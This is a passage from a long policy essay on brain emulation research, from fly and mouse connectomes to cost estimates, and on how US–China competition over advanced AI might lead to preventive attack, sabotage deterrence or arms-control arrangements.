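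If simple models are enough to emulate a brain, the last obstacle will probably be neuroscience or scanning, which would give the first country a larger lead than if it were computing power. In Sandberg's simulation, computing power was most often the last obstacle.

Computing power can also create a false impression of progress. Several teams have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, including one at Fudan University in Shanghai that reported 86 billion in 2024. Without a map of the wiring in an actual person's brain, such a simulation cannot do what a person can. An intelligence analyst who saw only the neuron count might not realize this.

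### Two flies

The most advanced results so far come from the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how Eon's engineers combined several existing pieces of work. They started from the published map of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and software predicts whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Signals from the simulated senses spread through this network, and its output steers a virtual body.

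Nobody trained the network to behave like a fly, so the demonstration is evidence that a wiring map holds much of the information behind simple behavior. Earlier evidence came from the brain model itself, which Philip Shiu, a scientist at Eon and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, published with other researchers in 2024. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

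However, the simulated fly cannot learn, because its connections never change. A saved state of it would therefore hold no skills learned during its life, and such skills are what would make copies of a person valuable. The map covered the brain but not the nerves that drive the legs, so the engineers had to guess which movement the brain's signals corresponded to and pass that instruction to the virtual body. Much of the detail of each step therefore probably came from the body software. Eon reported that the fly's behavior was 91 percent accurate, but the figure covers only a handful of behaviors. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had yet simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active, even at their resting level.

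The second result, which fills part of the gap, is a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Google, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and their partners published it on September 3, 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map has about 166,000 neurons and, by Nexithon Technologies' count, 124 million connections. Within days, hobbyists were using it to steer characters in computer games.

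Even in this map, people have checked the neurons at both ends of only 40 percent of the connections. The checking took an estimated 44 person-years, or one person-year for every 3,800 neurons. At that rate, a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million. Software will have to do nearly all of this work before anyone can map a mammal's brain.

### Plans for a mouse, and Stanford's digital brain

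One of the BRAIN CONNECTS teams is trying to find out whether a complete map of a mouse brain is feasible. The team aims to map 10 cubic millimeters, ten times as much as MICrONS covered, according to the grant summary in HigherGov's *Brain Connects*. The images may take up tens of petabytes, and a whole mouse brain is 50 times larger than the target volume. The team will start with the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory.

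Hardly anyone is funding brain emulation, as distinct from brain mapping. In May 2023 thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss ways of speeding up emulation, which some of them hoped would make advanced AI safer. The Foresight Institute's report on the meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), includes a proposal for low-fidelity mouse uploads. The participants voted for the best proposals, and the three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

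The workshop also shows how much informed people disagree about costs. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, argued that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. The zebrafish figure of $100 per neuron implies a cost tens of thousands of times higher for a human brain. McIntyre's estimate covered only scanning, while the zebrafish figure includes tracing and checking, but that explains only part of the gap. With estimates this far apart, a government could find expert support for very different conclusions about how close a rival was.

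On November 2, 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which plans to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. Over five years, its scientists aim to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people and train an AI model on them. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford would not say how much they are giving. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible.

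Despite its name, the project aims to build what Sandberg and Bostrom would call a simulation rather than an emulation. It relies on magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow, and on sensors that detect magnetic fields outside the head. Neither can distinguish single neurons. The model might predict how a brain scan will look when someone sees a face, but it would do so by learning patterns in the data, without reproducing the wiring that causes them.

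### What a rival could observe today

A foreign government can follow almost all of this work from public sources. Laboratories publish their methods and maps, grant summaries list how much tissue each team plans to scan, and Congress debates the American budget openly. If a state began a serious emulation project in secret, the first clue might be that some of this information stopped appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing about fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

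The same thing would be easy to spot in a field of 500 people, because if 50 of them took new jobs and fell silent, a tenth of the world's specialists would be missing. Large orders for electron microscopes would be another sign. The computers would be much less conspicuous than in 2008, because exabytes of storage and thousands of fast chips no longer stand out among data centers built for AI. Missing specialists may also become a weaker clue, since a project that used AI for tracing and modeling would need fewer of them.

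Misleading signs of brain emulation are currently more common than real ones. A suspicious government could be alarmed by a "digital twin" that copies no neurons, a simulation that has 86 billion neurons but doesn't reproduce any real person's wiring, or an accusation about brain-control weapons that doesn't describe them. An attack based only on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, is unlikely for now because the field is open, so an analyst who doubts a headline can usually look up the work behind it.

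### Which milestone governments would notice

The fly results do not seem to have changed how American officials think about the brain. The commission's staff did not mention Eon's demonstration in the paper they published six months later. Emulating a larger animal might get more attention, but the larger the animal, the less time would be left before a human emulation.

Suppose a project has just enough money to map and emulate one animal, and costs depend only on the number of neurons. The table shows how long it would take before the same budget could cover a human brain. Mapping costs per neuron have halved about every five years since the first roundworm map, and the last column assumes faster progress.

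| First success | How many times more neurons a human has | Wait if costs halve every five years | Wait if costs halve every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 520,000 | 95 years | 38 years |
| Mouse | 1,200 | 51 years | 21 years |
| Rhesus monkey | 13 | 19 years | 7 years |

More money would shorten each of these waits. To skip the wait, a government would have to spend 13 times as much after a monkey emulation and 1,200 times as much after a mouse emulation.

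An emulated mouse would probably be the first milestone to matter to specialists, especially if it passed a memory test. Researchers could train a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain, and test whether the emulation could run the same maze without training. Success would show that a scan can capture a learned skill, and most of the remaining work would be scaling up, which money can buy. The result might play the role that the discovery of fission did in 1938. However, governments learned what fission meant because physicists told them, and few emulation researchers have that kind of access.

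Governments would find an emulation of a monkey brain harder to ignore, and China may be better placed to attempt one. It has historically bred more research monkeys than any other country, while the United States has a shortage and is trying to move away from animal testing, according to NSCEB. American officials already worry that this shortage will help China take the lead in implants. They could have the same worry about emulation as soon as they took an interest in it.

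A slow human emulation would convince almost everyone that emulation works, but its owner's next steps would depend on how many chips were available. At 4,500 to 9,000 chips per copy, a country with a million suitable chips could run only 110 to 220 copies, too few to threaten another country's army. Rivals would have some time to catch up or negotiate, though less if the breakthrough came after chips had become much cheaper.

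## The race for advanced AI as a partial test, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can observe a race for emulation yet, but governments and companies are already racing for advanced AI, which offers much of the same benefit. Hanson and Shulman expected emulation to supply skilled intellectual work that its owner could copy and speed up. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now supply a good deal of it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Together they worked 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but OpenAI did not have to recruit or train 10,000 mathematicians.

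The AI race tests only part of the argument about emulation. AI has improved in steps that anyone can see by using the products, so no government has yet had to respond to a rival that suddenly gained millions of skilled workers.

### How governments have behaved so far

Governments announce their ambitions for AI, so it is easier to tell what each side expects to gain than it was with the atomic bomb. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that the world was nearing a point at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We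 need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

However, neither of the leading countries seems to expect the race to end in a single decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That is a far less urgent response than Stalin's to the bombing of Hiroshima.

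The leads have been short. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap was wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure exactly measures the gap between the two countries, since companies also have unreleased models. But both are far below the four-year American lead with the atomic bomb, and three months is close to the Soviet lead with the first satellite.

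The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but American companies sell access to their models to customers around the world, and several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. AI companies have mostly rented out their technology, as Hanson expected the owners of emulations to do. The American government has left the leading models in private hands, though Shulman doubted that any government would do so with emulation.

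Mazarr sees little sign that either government is considering an attack on the other's project. That fits the bargaining model of preventive war, in which a gradual shift in power leaves room for a deal. It would be more reassuring if the race had already produced a sudden shift and the two countries had stayed at peace.

### Whether a short lead could become decisive

A lead of three months would matter much more if it kept growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in February, models the conditions under which this would happen. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a country's lead that reinforces itself so strongly that a rival can no longer restore the balance through its own policies. The model compares a leader and a follower on the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have.

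The core of the model is easiest to see without the hardware. Let x be the leader's advantage in quality and z its advantage in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, they change at the rates

dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a and b measure how quickly each advantage fades as the follower catches up. β measures how much a country's AI improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The equations have the same form as Richardson's equations for arms spending, so the advantage grows without limit if βρ is greater than ab. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gap keeps widening.

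Hardware adds another feedback loop, because a richer leader can buy more chips and use more AI. The advantage in quality can also grow even without wider use, if better AI speeds up AI research enough. In the equations, this means a < 0. Burnham worried about this possibility.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with random values for most of these quantities. The table shows how often the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

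| Length of the initial head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income every year. In about a fifth of the runs, the two countries converged again, however long the head start had been.

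These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which an advantage in quality fades or grows from a range, and five eighths of the values in that range make the advantage grow by itself. About 78 percent of the runs with such values reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached it. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether AI can greatly accelerate its own improvement, which Sytsma assumes and does not explain. Sytsma also assumes that owners can control their AI and that it can do any work a person can. The assumption about work would also fit a good emulation.

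Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One option was to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its construction of new hardware. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases where AI did not speed up its own development, but in only 6 percent where it did. Acting earlier worked better. The United States, however, is restricting chips while it is ahead, which would widen the gap. A follower with no chips to withhold may have to either accept its position or try something more violent.

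Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a cautious yes by a different route. Today, countries' economies grow at rates that do not depend much on their size. If AI could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

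where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01 per year. The first grows by 2 percent a year to begin with and the second by 1 percent. After 40 years the first is six times as large as the second, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. The curve becomes infinite in year 50, so it must fail before then, but by that time the contest is over.

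Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so the rest of the world could combine and outgrow the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. Forethought estimates that a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would raise the American share to about 70 percent, and says that the United States and its allies already have more than half. They would still need goods that only others make, but a government might accept a temporary loss to gain permanent dominance.

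Forethought has a harder time answering another objection, that followers copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms make new machines, which would then be abroad. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

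A gap of three months after four years of export controls suggests that rivals can still nearly catch up by copying. The same would probably be true of emulation if companies sold emulation services openly. But a government could hide a few saved states more easily than an industry with millions of customers can hide its methods.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

A country that cannot be sure of winning might settle for stopping anyone else from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can already do this. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their view, if a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals will disable the project, whether they fear that the state will control the AI or lose control of it. The expectation of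 being sabotaged should deter states from trying.

The sabotage would start with spies finding out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees would then tamper with the training so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centers and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a project could protect itself. Underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build, and a project that used them would cost several hundred billion dollars. They think the Manhattan Project for AI proposed in the United States in 2024 would be especially vulnerable, since satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

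To keep such attacks from turning into a war, they also want each side to make clear in advance how it would respond at each step of an escalation, and to build large data centers far from cities. They want rivals to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary services.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr develops the case in his essay. He doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack. Each side would study the other's progress with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. He considers the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading, because the threat of mutual destruction deterred the Cold War powers by ensuring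 that each could retaliate after an attack and neither gained by going first, while a threat of sabotage works only if a country is ready to go first.

The threat also requires an unusual level of computer security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing but warns that security could become too good. If rivals could no longer use hacking or covert sabotage, they would have only missiles left, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

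An emulation project would be easier to deter in this way until its first success, because a rival would have to hit only a few scanning centers instead of hundreds of targets. An attacker might corrupt the scans without anyone noticing, because researchers would expect many failures anyway.

### Who would attack, and when

RAND researchers have also asked whether the prospect of AGI could lead to a preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists the conditions that create pressure for such a war. The finished study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies these conditions to three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in all of them. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

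The atomic record fits this well. The Americans who called for preventive war against the Soviet Union did so when the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviets had few or none, and Kennedy's officials considered attacking China when the United States was overwhelmingly stronger. One reason may be that a state with a monopoly can expect to suffer less in a war. For emulation, this moves the most dangerous period to the months after the first success, when the leading country decides whether to let a second project finish.

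The study raises a dilemma, according to the newsletter Import AI. Attacks become more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so experts who persuade politicians that the technology will transform the world may also make them readier to use force. Hanson gave the same warning about emulation in 2008.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model partly supports each view, depending on whether a small lead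 decides the race.

The most serious challenge to the argument about war is James Fearon's chapter in the book by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon, who also wrote the 1995 analysis of why bargaining fails, argues that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence. Until 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, so size mattered. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten those cities without defeating the army first. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it. A confrontation between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent.

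A country could escape this only by destroying all its rival's weapons or stopping all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same moment. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse them all together. The rival could respond with decoys, or move its missile submarines into inland lakes. A cyberattack might disable the rival's communications, but probably only for a while. A near-perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had already smuggled into a port.

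If Fearon is right, an emulation project would not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, so the main reason to attack the project would disappear. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection. Fearon's argument also depends on the attacker fearing retaliation, and Shulman's superorganisms might not fear it.

Leaders would also have to believe Fearon. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible. He sorts the ways to prevent such an attack into three groups: protecting projects so that it would fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. Threats of retaliation deter less well if the attacker can hide, as hackers and saboteurs often can. Mueller also suggests that China might be content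 to follow close behind the United States, in which case it would want to steal from American projects and would gain little by destroying them.

### Restraints on offer

Most proposals for restraint start with computer chips, because chips are physical objects that governments can count. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chip shipments and require features that report a chip's location, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They also suggest inspections and switches that rivals could jointly use to shut down a project. They consider a voluntary halt to AI unrealistic without a way to verify it, since each side would expect the other to continue in secret.

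A register of chips could be more useful against an emulation race than software inspections. Inspectors might not be able to tell whether a data center was running emulations, but they could estimate how many it could run. A country with 20,000 suitable chips could probably run only one or two human emulations, even if it broke every other rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe AI inspectors that would examine a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the project complied. These inspectors could work during the race for the first emulation, unlike the emulated inspectors in Shulman's protocol. The inspected country would still have to trust the machine they ran on.

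Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's industry and armed forces. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on hardware, watermarks or safety rules that would make military systems recognizable. Companies might join because members would buy from one another. Working emulations would pose the same inspection problem, but the scanning needed to create them uses unusual equipment that would be easier to recognize.

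At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 China proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Britain now wants the G20, the group of large economies that it will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact." Its four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office, are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and is kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting.

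The case for the compact rests partly on the limits of current safety work. The institute said there is no reliable proof that today's methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact would help if governments hurry because they underestimate that danger. But it would do little to reassure a state that was falling behind, because, as announced, it doesn't limit how much AI a country may have or ban attacks on a rival's project.

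Mazarr's alternative addresses that fear more directly. He suggests that the United States and China watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, make their societies and computer systems hard to disrupt, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience, and advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whether or not it wins the race. Resilience would support a promise not to attack, which is easy to break, because a state that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to break it.

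Shared danger could also make restraint easier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse or loss of control to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. Fear of losing control would probably be a weaker incentive to cooperate in a race for emulation.

### Whether an emulation race could still happen

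An emulation would now have to compete with AI as well as with people. It would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, according to the 2026 estimate. Renting 20,000 chips, a middle figure, at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 an hour for a senior professional. If computing costs halve every two years, the emulation would cost the same as the professional in about 15 years, but AI would also be much cheaper by then. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model today.

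Emulations might also be much slower than earlier writers imagined. A computer has to update every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and its chips must exchange results before the next step. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds on 20,000 chips, so they can't reach ten times human speed, which allows only 10 microseconds. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network. Chips designed for the purpose could change this. Without them, a four-year lead would give about 20 years of work, rather than Salamon's 4,000.

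A country also could not run many emulations. One forecast puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, which would run about 5,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. No government is likely to start a war over a few hundred expensive workers when its rival has millions of AI agents. Researchers might find ways to compress an emulation a thousandfold or more, but they do not know how to do this without losing the person's long-term memory and character.

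Brain research could still affect the AI race before it produced an emulation. A developer might train a model on brain recordings to imitate what a person would do over the next few seconds or minutes, without mapping every neuron. Some people worry that emulation research would speed up AI. They argue that a complete emulation must reproduce how humans learn, so its makers would have to discover how that learning works, which AI companies badly want to know. Others reply that small studies have already measured most of what a large wiring map would reveal about learning in the cortex. One estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If emulation research does speed up AI as much as some fear, a rival would watch brain laboratories mainly for clues about AI.

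Emulation would matter much more if governments agreed to halt advanced AI. It would then be one of the few remaining ways to get researchers that a country could copy, and a treaty that covered only AI would leave it legal. A country could race for emulation without breaking the treaty, then use the emulations to resume AI work faster than anyone else. Negotiators would have to include emulation in the halt or accept that they might be starting a new race. For emulation to matter in this way, the halt would also have to last long enough for someone to develop it, which would probably take more than a year. If the halt had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have only about a one in three chance of surviving a year.

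Very capable AI could speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons and modeling how they change, but technicians would still have to prepare tissue, scan brains and test the results on mice. Those steps would probably take more than a year, though they might take six months if everything worked the first time. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and a few thousand workers, or robots to replace them. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, so the project would need new factories. A rival would probably notice these, though by then it would have more reason to fear the AI that made the project possible than the project itself.

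A government might also want emulations because it did not trust its AI. A few dozen emulated officers who had passed the loyalty tests Shulman described might be worth even $40,000 an hour each if they supervised AI systems or guarded nuclear weapons. Countries that agreed to keep humans in control would then have to decide whether an emulated officer counts as human. Skeptics answer that a small error in modeling how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality as a drug would. They also argue that developers can examine an AI more thoroughly than a scanned mind. But even a few trusted emulations could shift the balance of power if they let one country safely use AI that its rivals did not dare to use.
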